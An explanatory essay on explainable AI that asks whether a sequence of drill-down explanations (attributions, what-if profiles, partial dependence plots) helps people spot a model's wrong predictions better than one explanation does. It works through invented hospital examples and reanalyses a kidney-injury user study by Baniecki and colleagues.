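# Why several explanations in sequence can beat one for understanding model errors

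## Explanations of predictions and how understanding is tested

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research tries to make the predictions of machine learning models understandable to the people who use them. Anyone can read a short decision tree from top to bottom and see how it reaches its answer. Other models combine hundreds of trees or millions of numerical weights. For these "black-box" models, researchers have written separate programs that explain a prediction after the model makes it. A specialist, such as a physician, must still decide whether to trust the prediction, and a practical question is whether one explanation is enough for this or several help more.

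A one-shot explanation is a single explanation of a prediction, with no follow-up. Sequential explanations are several explanations of the same prediction or model, given one after another. In a drill-down sequence, each explanation examines something the previous one raised. For example, if the first lists a blood value as the main reason for a prediction, the second looks at that blood value. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, argue for sequences because any single method gives only one perspective on a model and each answer raises new questions. They wrote rules for which explanation may follow which, and tried the idea on predictions of kidney injury. The argument is plausible, but a longer series takes more time and gives the reader more to misread, so only experiments can settle whether it helps people understand a model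 better than a single explanation does.

### Five explanations of one patient's risk

A fictional hospital uses a model to predict the probability that a patient will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge, and flags everyone above 0.50. One patient, a 71-year-old woman with low haemoglobin and four admissions in the past year, has a predicted risk of 0.62. The average prediction for all the hospital's patients is 0.20.

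A feature attribution lists how much each input feature raised or lowered her prediction. Hers might read: earlier admissions +0.25, haemoglobin +0.14, age +0.06, no diabetes −0.03. These sum to 0.42, which is not her risk. Attributions of this kind add up to the prediction only once one adds the average prediction as a baseline: 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62. (Baniecki and colleagues leave the baseline out of their formula, which is then exact only when the average prediction happens to be zero.)

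There are several ways to compute the list of attributions. Break-down fixes the features at the patient's values one at a time and records how the average prediction changes at each step, so its result can depend on the order. Shapley values average over all possible orders. LIME fits a simple model to the black box's outputs for slightly altered copies of the patient's data and takes the attributions from that simple model. These attributions need not add up to the original prediction. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that methods applied after the fact rarely capture a complex model's reasoning in full, and that users cannot check how close a given explanation comes.

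A what-if profile is a curve of how one prediction changes as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. The papers call it *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things equal". In symbols,

g(z) = f(x with feature j set to z),

where f is the model, x is the patient's data, j is the feature under study and z is the trial value. For the woman's earlier admissions, the profile might look like this:

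| Admissions in the past year (z) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk g(z) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

At z = 4, her true value, the curve passes through her actual prediction. The attribution gave this feature a single number, +0.25, while the profile shows that most of the rise comes in one jump between the second and third admissions. Setting her admissions to zero lowers the prediction by 0.32, more than the attribution of 0.25, because the attribution compares her with the hospital's patients in general rather than with a patient who has never been admitted. If few patients have five admissions in a year, the model had little data to learn from at the right-hand end of the curve, so its predictions there may be less reliable.

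A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. With two admissions instead of four, the woman's risk would have been 0.36 and the hospital would not have flagged her. This counterfactual is one point on the what-if profile, but others may change several features together. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives the example of a refused loan applicant who wants to know how to get approved. The patient can't undo past admissions, so a counterfactual about haemoglobin would seem more useful to her. But it would describe only how the model responds to a different haemoglobin value, and would not be evidence that treating her anaemia keeps her out of hospital.

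All three of these explanations are local, meaning that each concerns one prediction. Global explanations concern the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and researchers can build them by averaging local ones. One common way to rank features by global importance is to take the absolute values of every patient's attributions, average them for each feature and sort the results. Without absolute values, a feature that adds 0.20 for one patient and subtracts 0.20 for another would appear unimportant because the two would cancel out. Another method, permutation importance, shuffles one feature's values among the patients and measures how much worse the model then performs. The ranking might put age first and earlier admissions, the feature behind this woman's high score, third. The reader would then know that earlier admissions matter less for most other people.

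A partial dependence plot averages the what-if profiles in the same way. For n patients with profiles g₁ to gₙ, its height at z is

G(z) = (1/n) × [g₁(z) + g₂(z) + … + gₙ(z)].

Suppose this average curve rises from 0.21 at two admissions to 0.24 at three. The woman's own curve rises by 0.23 over the same step, so the model treats her differently from the typical patient, and a reader would want to know why. An average curve can also be flat even when a feature affects the predictions. If predicted risk rises with the feature for half the patients and falls equally for the other half, the changes cancel out, and someone who saw only the average would conclude that the feature does nothing.

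### Two tests of understanding

The simplest way to find out whether people understand a model is to ask them. For example, *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025) had participants rate the statement "I can predict how the model will behave." These ratings measure subjective understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, separates this from objective understanding, which people demonstrate on a task, because the two often differ.

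One such task is the simulation task, in which people predict what the model will output for a given input. In a typical version, Baer and colleagues gave participants 20 training cases. Participants guessed how the model classified each one and were then shown its classification. Next, they guessed on 20 test cases without feedback. Their score was the share of test guesses that matched the model's classifications, whether or not those were correct.

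Rong and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, note that simulation is a fair test only when the model is simple enough for a person to hold in mind. For larger models, researchers often ask easier questions, such as which features the model uses or whether increasing one feature would raise or lower the prediction.

In error detection, the participant judges from the explanations whether a prediction is right or wrong. The participant sees the prediction but not the true outcome, which in this case is whether the woman came back within 30 days. The researchers know the outcome because they work with past cases.

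A person can do well at predicting a model's output (simulation) but badly at spotting its errors, or the reverse. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) explains why by separating three things: the rule that links inputs to true outcomes, the rule that links inputs to the model's predictions, and the set of cases where the two disagree. Simulation requires only the model's rule, while spotting an error also requires some knowledge of the true outcome.

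An engineer at the fictional hospital has studied the model and knows that its output jumps at the third admission. She can simulate it well but has no idea whether a particular patient will return. A physician reads the woman's notes and finds that all four admissions were planned overnight stays for infusions, which indicate little about her health. He has good reason to think that 0.62 is too high, but he might do no better than guess at the model's output for the next patient.

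Chen and colleagues turn this into a formal claim. Explanations usually come from the model alone, and they assume that its prediction is already the best it can offer for that input, so the explanation holds no extra information about the truth. Unless we assume that people already know something about the task, explanations can therefore help them understand the model but not recognize its errors. Most people do know something about the task, so explanations can still help them spot errors. For example, an engineer who distrusts the jump between the second and third admission is relying on her belief that patients' health rarely collapses at the third visit. If that belief is wrong, the explanation will lead her to reject a sound prediction.

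An average over different tests can hide differences in performance between them. Waterschoot and colleagues gave each participant two simulation questions, two about counterfactuals and two on error detection, and combined the six answers into one accuracy rate. Someone with both simulation questions right, one counterfactual right and both error questions wrong scores 50%, as does someone with the simulation and error results reversed. Waterschoot and colleagues also see value in analysing the tasks separately. Baer and colleagues rely on simulation as evidence of understanding, but accept that no single ability captures understanding in full.

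### Scoring right and wrong predictions separately

A study of error detection should report more than the share of errors readers catch. On a test with six right and six wrong predictions, a reader who calls every prediction wrong scores 100% on the errors and 50% overall, despite having learned nothing from the explanations. If the study reported only the share of errors caught, this reader would rank above anyone who used the explanations but missed an error.

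| Reader | Wrong predictions identified (of 6) | Right predictions identified (of 6) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every prediction wrong | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| Accepts every prediction | 0 | 6 | 50% |
| Careful reader with one explanation | 3 | 5 | 67% |
| Same reader after three more | 5 | 3 | 67% |

The last two rows matter most for comparing one explanation with several. With several, the reader catches five in six errors instead of half, but also rejects three sound predictions instead of one, so the overall score is unchanged. The extra explanations may only have made the reader more suspicious, since each added chart is another place to find something odd.

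Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory, a framework long used in psychology, for separating these possibilities. It distinguishes sensitivity, meaning how well people can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, their tendency to report an error given the same evidence. The standard measure of sensitivity is

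d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The measure is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong predictions that the reader flags and F is the share of right predictions that the reader flags. The function z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve, and is 0 for one half, about 0.97 for five sixths and about −0.97 for one sixth. With one explanation, the careful reader has H = 3/6 and F = 1/6, so d′ = 0 + 0.97 = 0.97. With four, H = 5/6 and F = 3/6, so d′ = 0.97 − 0 = 0.97. By this measure, the reader is more willing to flag predictions after four explanations but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

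The even split between right and wrong predictions gives the experiment enough errors to study, but a hospital would be unlikely to deploy a model that was wrong half the time. If 10 predictions in 100 were wrong, the reader who accepts everything would score 90% and the one who rejects everything 10%, with no change in the skill of either. A lower threshold for complaining would also lead readers to reject many more correct predictions than in the experiment, because there would be more of them.

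### Three kinds of reader

The engineer at the fictional hospital represents machine-learning practitioners, who are trained to build models. The physician represents domain specialists, who are trained in the field where the model is used. Both groups are often called "experts" without distinction. Lay users have neither kind of training, although they may be the people the prediction is about.

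These readers also want different things from an explanation. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, doctors mainly want the true answer for the case in front of them, model developers look for errors so they can change the model, and auditors check whether it complies with the law. Patients also care most about the true answer, but a loan applicant may care more about how the model decides and how to appeal its decision.

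Ease of recruitment influences whom researchers test. Lay participants are easy to find through online platforms, and Rong and colleagues list studies with more than a thousand of them. Medical specialists are harder to recruit. One study in the same survey had fourteen medical professionals, and another had five radiologists. With so few people, researchers often have each participant work through every version of the explanations instead of comparing separate groups. Baer and colleagues invented a task with artificial data so that no participant could have prior knowledge of it. This isolates what people learn from the explanation, but it also removes the knowledge a physician would use to catch a mistake.

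The participants in the kidney-injury study were data science students and researchers. They could probably read a what-if profile more fluently than most physicians, but most of them would have had much less medical knowledge for judging whether the curve made sense for the patient.

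## How a drill-down sequence is built

A drill-down sequence begins, for example, when a reader opens a what-if profile because an attribution ranked one feature highest. Baniecki and colleagues published rules for the later steps in a 2020 preprint and a 2023 journal article. They expect each answer to raise the next question, so they reject the search for a single best explanation method. They call the problem with single explanations the Rashomon effect, meaning that different views of one model can seem to contradict each other. In machine learning, the term usually refers to different models that fit the same data about equally well.

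### What to explain, and how

The scheme sorts explanations by what they explain and how they explain it. An explanation can cover a single prediction, the whole model or the data. It can take the form of an analysis of parts, which shows how much each feature matters, a profile, which shows how the outcome changes as one feature varies, or a distribution, which shows which values are common or rare.

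| | Parts | Profile | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | Break-down, Shapley values, LIME | What-if profile | – |
| Whole model | Permutation importance, average absolute Shapley values | Partial dependence plot | – |
| Data | Correlations between pairs of features | Scatter plot | Histogram, box plot, bar chart |

Baniecki and colleagues place 17 methods in this scheme, filling seven of its nine cells. The bottom row involves no model, but a histogram of patients' ages, for example, can still affect how much a reader trusts a prediction for a 95-year-old.

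Two explanations from the same cell answer the same question and may disagree, unlike explanations from different cells, which answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two attributions of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same feature order. Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline. A second attribution may therefore leave a reader unsure which to believe, whereas a what-if profile adds information that neither attribution contains.

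### Rules for the next step

Baniecki and colleagues wrote their scheme as a context-free grammar, a device that linguists use to describe which sentences a language allows. Each rule replaces one symbol with a string of others, whatever stands around it. Three of the rules are:

```
instance_explanation → instance_parts · instance_parts_

instance_parts_ → Select_Variable · instance_profile · instance_profile_ · instance_parts_
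                | model_parts · model_parts_ · instance_parts_
                | ε

instance_profile_ → data_distribution · instance_profile_
                  | model_profile · model_profile_ · instance_profile_
                  | ε
```

"Instance" means the single case under study, such as one patient. The arrow means "may become", the dot means "followed by", the vertical bar separates alternatives and ε stands for nothing. An underscore at the end of a name changes its meaning, so `instance_parts` stands for an attribution and `instance_parts_` for whatever may come after one.

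The explanation of a single prediction starts with an attribution. The reader may then look at the what-if profile of a chosen feature, check feature importance across the whole model, or stop. After a what-if profile, the reader may check how common the feature's values are, compare the profile with the model's average profile, or stop.

A short sequence comes out of these rules as follows:

1. Start with `instance_explanation`.
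2. The first rule turns it into `instance_parts · instance_parts_`.
3. Choose Shapley values as the attribution: `SHAP_Attribution · instance_parts_`.
4. Follow up by picking a feature: `SHAP_Attribution · Select_Variable · instance_profile · instance_profile_ · instance_parts_`.
5. The only method available for `instance_profile` is the what-if profile, so the third item becomes `Ceteris_Paribus`.
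6. Use the third rule to add a distribution, and choose a histogram for it: `SHAP_Attribution · Select_Variable · Ceteris_Paribus · Histogram · instance_profile_ · instance_parts_`.
7. Replace both remaining symbols with ε.

The result is an attribution, a choice of feature, a what-if profile and a histogram.

Under these rules, a what-if profile can appear only after an attribution. An attribution alone is a complete sequence, since ε can replace everything after it, so the grammar also covers single explanations. Sequences have no maximum length, because `instance_parts_` reappears at the end of its own replacements. The rules allow only one local attribution per sequence, although Baniecki and colleagues showed participants two in their kidney-injury study.

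The grammar specifies which kinds of question can be combined, regardless of the numbers in an explanation. After an attribution, the reader may select any feature, whatever its value, and no rule determines when the reader has seen enough. The grammar also doesn't specify which question would expose a mistake in a particular case.

### Six questions about a footballer

To illustrate the scheme, Baniecki and colleagues trained a model on data from the football video game FIFA 20 to predict players' market value. The model predicted a value of 38 million euros for Cristiano Ronaldo, and they asked six questions about that prediction.

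The sequence began with an attribution to find out which features mattered most. Ronaldo's reactions and ball control raised the prediction most, and age was the only feature that lowered it, which a reader could not have learned from the prediction alone.

The attribution gave Ronaldo's age a single negative number, so the next question was what the model would predict if he were younger or older. *Step 9. Ceteris Paribus*, a page of an online tutorial, describes the same sequence, in which someone who knows which features most influenced a prediction next wants to know how, and by how much. In Ronaldo's what-if profile, the predicted values at the two extremes of age differ more than threefold. The profile shows how, and how much, his predicted value changes with age, whereas the attribution gave only age's total effect relative to a baseline.

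The what-if profile does not show how many players there are of each age, however, so its curve looks equally reliable at every age. A histogram of ages showed that the vast majority of players in the data are younger than Ronaldo, so the model may be less reliable for players like him. Of the six steps, the histogram comes closest to a warning about a possible error.

The fourth question was whether the relation between age and value is typical. The partial dependence plot shows that, across players, age reduces the predicted value about fivefold when skills stay the same. Ronaldo's curve follows the same pattern, but his curve alone could not have shown that the pattern is typical.

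To draw this curve while keeping skills the same, the software has the model predict values for teenagers with a veteran's skills, and few such players exist. Baniecki and colleagues suspected that younger players have lower skills, so they plotted players' average value at each age from the raw data, where teenagers have the skills of real teenagers. They put this chart beside the partial dependence plot and left the comparison to the reader. A gap between the two could come from skills that change with age or from a model that fits the data badly, but readers can't see the gap from the partial dependence plot alone.

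The last question was which features matter most across all players. The top three were reactions, age and ball control, the same three that stood out for Ronaldo, so the model's estimate of his value depends on much the same features as its estimates for other players. Ronaldo's attribution could not have shown this because it covered only him.

This final question follows up on the attribution at the start, not on the question before it. In the grammar's tree for the example, global importance is a second branch from that attribution. The histogram and the partial dependence plot both branch off from the what-if profile, and the raw data branch off from the partial dependence plot. A reader can thus go several steps into one feature and then return to an earlier point.

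Baniecki and colleagues conclude that no single explanation gives as much information as the sequence. This is almost guaranteed, because the sequence contains every one of those explanations. Their example clearly shows how the steps connect, but it isn't evidence that they help, because Baniecki and colleagues chose the questions themselves, didn't use a prediction known to be wrong, and didn't test any reader's understanding.

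*modelStudio*, by Baniecki and Biecek (2023), is a free package for the R programming language that implements the scheme. It computes the explanations in advance and puts them on a single web page. Baniecki and Biecek first introduced the package in 2019, before they published the grammar. Users choose a case and a feature and can arrange the panels as they like, so they can follow the grammar one step at a time or view several charts at once in their own order.

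### A spike that the attribution cannot show

The following example is invented. A model predicts the risk of kidney injury from two blood values: creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, and myoglobin, a protein that damaged muscle releases. The average prediction is 0.30, and the hospital flags everyone above 0.50. One man has high myoglobin and a creatinine level of 1.60 milligrams per decilitre. His attribution is

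0.30 + 0.25 (creatinine) + 0.05 (myoglobin) = 0.60.

This looks sensible. Raised creatinine is a common sign of kidney trouble, and a physician who saw only these numbers would have little reason to object. The what-if profile for creatinine looks quite different:

| Creatinine | Below 1.55 | 1.55 to 1.65 | Above 1.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

If the patient's creatinine rose from 1.60 to 1.70, his predicted risk would fall from 0.60 to 0.45 and the hospital would no longer flag him. That makes no medical sense, because higher creatinine should not indicate healthier kidneys. He is above the threshold only because his creatinine falls in a narrow range, where the model may have learned a chance pattern in its training data.

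The attribution doesn't show this because of how break-down calculates it. According to *Step 8. Shapley values and the Break-down plots*, from the same tutorial, break-down puts the features with the largest attributions first, which here means creatinine. It starts from the average prediction for all patients, 0.30. It then gives every patient the man's creatinine value, which raises the average to 0.55, so creatinine receives 0.25. Finally, it gives every patient his myoglobin value as well, so that all their values match his. The average rises to 0.60, so myoglobin receives 0.05.

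This calculation doesn't include what the model would predict for him at 1.50 or 1.70. Other creatinine values enter only through the overall average of 0.30, where they are averaged with everything else, so a model with no spike can produce the same attribution. Suppose half the hospital's patients have high myoglobin, half have normal myoglobin, and creatinine has the same distribution in both halves. The table compares two models.

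| | Below 1.55 (80% of patients) | 1.55 to 1.65 (10%) | Above 1.65 (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiked model, high myoglobin | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Spiked model, normal myoglobin | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Rising model, high myoglobin | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Rising model, normal myoglobin | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Both models predict 0.30 on average over all patients, 0.55 on average once everyone has the man's creatinine, and 0.60 for the man himself, so their break-down attributions are identical. Their Shapley values are identical too. Taking myoglobin first gives it 0.11 and leaves 0.19 for creatinine in both models, so averaging the two orders gives 0.22 for creatinine and 0.08 for myoglobin. A physician cannot tell from the attribution alone whether the hospital uses the sensible model or the spiked one, but she can tell from the what-if profile.

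The attribution also gives a wrong idea of the man's risk at other creatinine levels. No creatinine value takes him below 0.38 in the spiked model, but subtracting creatinine's 0.25 from 0.60 suggests a risk of 0.35 without its contribution. The mismatch arises because creatinine's effect depends on myoglobin. The tutorial warns that additive attributions often oversimplify models with such interactions.

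The physician could now drill down further. The partial dependence plot for the spiked model runs from about 0.26 to 0.55 and back to 0.41, so the spike affects patients in general. A histogram would show that one patient in ten falls in the band, and the raw data would show how many of those patients developed kidney injury. If injuries rise steadily with creatinine in the records, the spike comes from the model. If the records contain the same spike, the model has reproduced a real pattern in its data, and she would need to find out whether it would recur in new patients. Even then she could only suspect an error, because the man may develop kidney injury whatever the shape of the curve.

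### How common the blind spot is

The two models in the table illustrate a general result that Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The result applies to attributions that are complete and linear, as Shapley values are. Completeness means that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. Linearity means that when features do not interact, each one's attribution depends on that feature alone. The result shows that for any attribution value and any local behaviour, some model has both. For example, a feature can have an attribution of +0.25 in one model whose prediction rises with the feature and in another whose prediction falls.

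Suppose a reader has to decide, from the attribution alone, whether a model's prediction rises or falls as a feature increases. Let p be her chance of answering correctly for the rising model that suits her method least, and q the same for falling models. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that

p + q ≤ 1.

A coin toss gives ½ + ½ = 1, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than the coin. The theorem covers neural networks and other models that can take any shape made of joined straight lines. It does not apply directly to models whose predictions change in steps, such as those made of decision trees, but the invented example shows that the same failure can happen with them.

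A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on eight standard datasets, training ten networks for each. They checked whether attributions revealed if raising a feature would raise the output. Shapley values came close to random guessing. LIME and two methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images all the methods were comparable to guessing. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. A what-if profile does this for one feature of one case, so it is a natural next step after an attribution.

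A small calculation shows how an attribution can mislead even without interactions. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂²

and a person with x₂ = 4. If the features are independent, the Shapley value of x₂ is its own contribution minus its average contribution, or −16 + (average of x₂²). When x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, the average square is 13 and the Shapley value is −3. When it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average square is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. The model is the same in both populations, and a small increase in x₂ lowers this person's score at the same rate, 8 points per unit. Only the people she is compared with have changed.

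Between these two populations, the Shapley value passes through zero when x₂ is spread between 2 and about 5.7. The attribution would then list x₂ as irrelevant, although the model responds to it strongly.

That is a particular problem for drill-down sequences, because the attribution is supposed to tell the reader where to start. A model with twelve features has twelve what-if profiles, and a reader who opens only the top feature's profile will miss a spike in a feature whose attribution is near zero. The grammar allows any feature to come next, so the mistake comes from the habit of following the largest attribution, but a reader short of time has little else to go by.

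The what-if profile also has a limitation, because it changes one feature while the others stay fixed. The textbook chapter *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* explains that this is misleading when the features are correlated. If creatinine and myoglobin tended to rise together in real patients, a profile that lowered one and kept the other high would partly describe patients who hardly exist. A chart of how the two features relate in the data would reveal this problem, which is another reason to include the grammar's bottom row.

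### From new information to better judgement

A second explanation can contain information that the first lacks, but people may not use it. A physician could see the spike, notice mainly that the curve is highest at the man's own value, and take this to confirm that creatinine explains his risk. She could think of a medical reason for the narrow band, or be too busy to open the chart.

Baniecki and colleagues link their argument for long sequences to 2020 user studies by Fürnkranz and colleagues, in which people found longer rules no less plausible than shorter ones. But people can find an explanation plausible without using it to spot a wrong prediction, and a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction may even do harm. The kidney-injury study by Baniecki and colleagues is more relevant because its participants had to judge whether predictions were right.

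This reasoning also doesn't show that explanations should be given one at a time. A physician who received the attribution and the what-if profile together on one page would have the same information as one who opened them in turn. The creatinine example supports adding the second chart, whether it appears with the first or after it.

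## An experiment on spotting wrong predictions of kidney injury

Baniecki and colleagues tested whether people judge a model's predictions better after several explanations than after one. Thirty participants judged whether predictions for 12 hospital patients were right, first from one chart, then from two, and finally from four. Correct judgements rose from 52.2% with one chart to 65.8% with four. The study appeared online in 2023 and in a printed journal issue in 2024, and it is cited under both years.

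### The patients and the model

The data came from 390 patients with COVID-19 in the internal diseases department of a Polish hospital, 18% of whom developed acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The records held 12 features from each patient's admission: the blood levels of creatinine and myoglobin, five chronic diseases such as diabetes, and five signs of COVID-19 such as fever or the need for a ventilator. Every feature except the two blood levels was a yes or no. Baniecki and colleagues wanted data that participants could grasp quickly. They also altered the original values slightly to protect the patients' anonymity.

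They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It had 100 trees, each limited to three questions per patient. With a threshold of 0.5, the model classified 89.6% of patients correctly. It flagged 86.6% of those who developed kidney injury, but more than a third of the patients it flagged did not develop the injury.

During training, Baniecki and colleagues weighted the patients by outcome, which spread the model's outputs fairly evenly between 0 and 1. An output of 0.6 is therefore not a 60% chance of kidney injury. Suppose the weights made the two outcomes count equally and the outputs matched the weighted data well. An output of 0.6 then means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in the weighted data, and the odds among real patients are

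1.5 × 0.18/0.82 = 0.33,

or a risk of about 25%. Three in four such patients would stay free of kidney injury. Baniecki and colleagues give exactly this kind of case, an output of 0.6 for a patient who did not develop the injury, as their example of a wrong prediction. Some of the model's errors may thus have come from its cautious threshold and from chance, which no chart of the model's behaviour could reveal.

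### One chart, two charts, four charts

For each patient, participants went through three screens, and each screen kept the charts from the one before:

1. **One chart:** a break-down attribution.
2. **Two charts:** the attribution and a what-if profile of the feature with the highest value in it.
3. **Four charts:** the same two, plus Shapley values and a what-if profile of an arbitrarily chosen feature.

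On every screen, participants answered the question "Is the class predicted by the model for this patient accurate?" They could answer yes or no, qualified by "definitely" or "rather", or choose "I don't know". They could change their answer from one screen to the next. The model was wrong about six of the 12 patients. On the last screen, participants also picked the explanation that had influenced them most.

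Some global explanations stayed available throughout: the permutation importance of the features, partial dependence plots for the two most important ones, and the distributions of those two.

Adding the second chart was a drill-down step because the what-if profile examined the feature that the attribution ranked highest. The next two charts did not drill down further. One showed Shapley values, which serve the same purpose as the break-down chart, and the other examined a feature chosen arbitrarily rather than because of anything on the earlier screens.

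### Data science students, not physicians

Baniecki and colleagues invited people by email and received 46 responses, of which 31 were complete. They excluded one person who had answered "I don't know" every time. Their table of backgrounds covers all 31 people who finished:

| Background | Participants (of 31) |
|---|---|
| Third year of study | 17 |
| Fourth or fifth year of study | 10 |
| Other, such as a PhD | 4 |
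| No experience with machine learning in medicine | 9 |
| One medical machine learning project | 18 |
| Several such projects, or work with medical staff | 4 |

The article describes the participants as data science practitioners and, in places, as machine learning experts, though most were still students. On a scale from 1 (no experience) to 6 (extensive experience), 20 of the 31 rated their experience with explainable machine learning at 3 or lower. They were still better prepared than a random online sample, and Baniecki and colleagues preferred fewer but better answers to those of many lay participants.

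The medical setting was realistic, but participants did an engineer's job. Baniecki and colleagues describe it as an audit in which a developer looks for odd model behaviour before a hospital starts using the model. They name physicians as a group for future studies.

### Accuracy and confidence both rose

| Measure | One chart | Four charts | Change | p (t test) | p (Wilcoxon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
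| Accuracy | 52.2% | 65.8% | +13.6 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Confidence | 23.1% | 35.3% | +12.2 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| "I don't know" | 12.8% | 5.2% | −7.5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that were correct, whether participants chose "definitely" or "rather". Confidence is the share of "definitely" answers, including wrong ones.

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the extra charts made no difference on average. The t test uses the size of the change in each case, while the Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses only the ranking of the changes, so a single extreme case affects it less. Both tests treat the 12 cases as the sample, so they can indicate whether the result would hold for other patients like these, but not how much the effect varied between participants.

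Accuracy can rise just because people stop answering "I don't know", which always counts as a failure. If every participant who stopped giving that answer had tossed a coin instead, accuracy would have risen by a little under 4 points. It actually rose by 13.6 points, and clearly incorrect answers fell from 35% to 29%. Among yes-or-no answers, the correct share rose from about 60% to about 69%. Baniecki and colleagues do not report these figures, but they follow from the published percentages. The improvement was real for these participants and cases, but with four charts they still misjudged or could not judge a third of the predictions.

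### Most of the gain came with the second chart

Baniecki and colleagues tested only the overall change from one chart to four, but they list accuracy and confidence for each case on each screen in an appendix. The table below converts their percentages into numbers of participants out of 30.

| Case | Correct, one chart | Correct, two | Correct, four | "Definitely", one chart | "Definitely", two | "Definitely", four |
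|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 25 | 25 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| 2 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 | 24 | 22 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 10 | 15 | 22 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| 9 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 15 | 13 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 11 | 20 | 24 | 23 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
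| 12 | 3 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| **All (of 360)** | **188** | **229** | **237** | **83** | **106** | **127** |

The what-if profile added 41 correct judgements, and the last two charts together added 8. The profile accounts for 11.4 of the 13.6 percentage points gained.

The appendix also gives the standard deviation of each change across the 12 cases, which is enough to test the two steps separately. The formula is

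t = average change ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √12).

For the accuracy gained with the last two charts, t is 2.2 ÷ (10.9 ÷ √12) = 0.7. This is below the value of about 2.2 needed for significance at the usual 5% level with 12 cases.

| Step | Change in accuracy | t | Change in confidence | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chart to two | +11.4 | 2.7 | +6.4 | 1.8 |
| Two charts to four | +2.2 | 0.7 | +5.8 | 2.3 |

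These t values are recalculations that do not appear in the article. They suggest that the what-if profile made participants more accurate, while the last two charts mainly made them more certain.

But twelve cases are too few to be sure of that contrast. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy from the last two charts runs from about −5 to +9 points, so they may have raised accuracy noticeably or lowered it somewhat. A direct test of whether the what-if profile helped more than the last two charts gives a t of only about 1.4. Much of the contrast also comes from case 12. Without it, the what-if profile would have added 8.5 points and the last two charts 4.2.

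All participants saw the what-if profile before the Shapley values, so they had more mistakes left to correct when they saw the profile. The last two charts might have brought a larger gain if participants had seen them earlier.

### Two patients for whom the extra charts worked differently

In case 12, only 3 of the 30 participants were correct after the break-down chart. That number rose to 16 with the what-if profile and fell to 10 with all four charts, so at least six people gave up a correct answer.

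The article does not explain this reversal. The what-if profile may have revealed something important, and the later charts may have distracted participants from it. The Shapley values may also have repeated what the break-down chart showed, which had misled almost everyone. Participants saw the Shapley values and the extra profile at the same time, so the data cannot show which changed their minds.

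In Case 6, by contrast, the number of correct participants rose from 10 to 15 with the what-if profile and to 22 with all four charts. More than half of that improvement came after the second chart.

It was therefore best to stop after two charts for one patient and after four for the other. A physician who does not know the true outcome has no obvious way to tell these patients apart.

Baniecki and colleagues mention the fall in case 12 and a smaller one in case 10, where the what-if profile reduced the number of correct participants from 15 to 13. Their appendix shows that the number also fell after the last two charts, by two in case 5 and by one in case 11. Still, between the first screen and the last, the number rose in eleven of the twelve cases and stayed at 27 in case 3.

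### Certainty without accuracy

In case 3, the what-if profile raised the number of "definitely" answers from 9 to 18, while the number of participants who were correct stayed at 27 of 30. The added confidence may be harmless there, since most participants were correct. In case 11, the last two charts raised the number of "definitely" answers from 6 to 12, while one fewer participant was correct.

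Case 8 is more worrying because the what-if profile, which helped in most cases, seems to have strengthened a false belief. After seeing it, 13 participants gave a "definitely" answer but only 2 of the 30 were correct, so at least 11 were certain and wrong, compared with at least 4 after the break-down chart alone. With four charts, 10 were certain and 6 were correct, so at least 4 were still certain and wrong.

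Confidence fell between the first screen and the last only in case 12, where the number of "definitely" answers dropped from 8 to 4. Nearly everyone began with the wrong answer there, so some loss of confidence was appropriate. Baniecki and colleagues treat greater confidence as a benefit and as a possible sign of greater trust. But it is a benefit only when accuracy keeps pace, which probably did not happen with the last two charts.

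Participants' own ratings also fit poorly with their performance. When they picked the explanation that had influenced them most, the answers were as follows:

| Most influential explanation | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Break-down chart | 16.7% |
| What-if profile of the top feature | 27.5% |
| Shapley values, the extra what-if profile, or both | 35.3% |
| Comparison of local with global explanations | 19.2% |
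| None, the answer was random | 0.5% |
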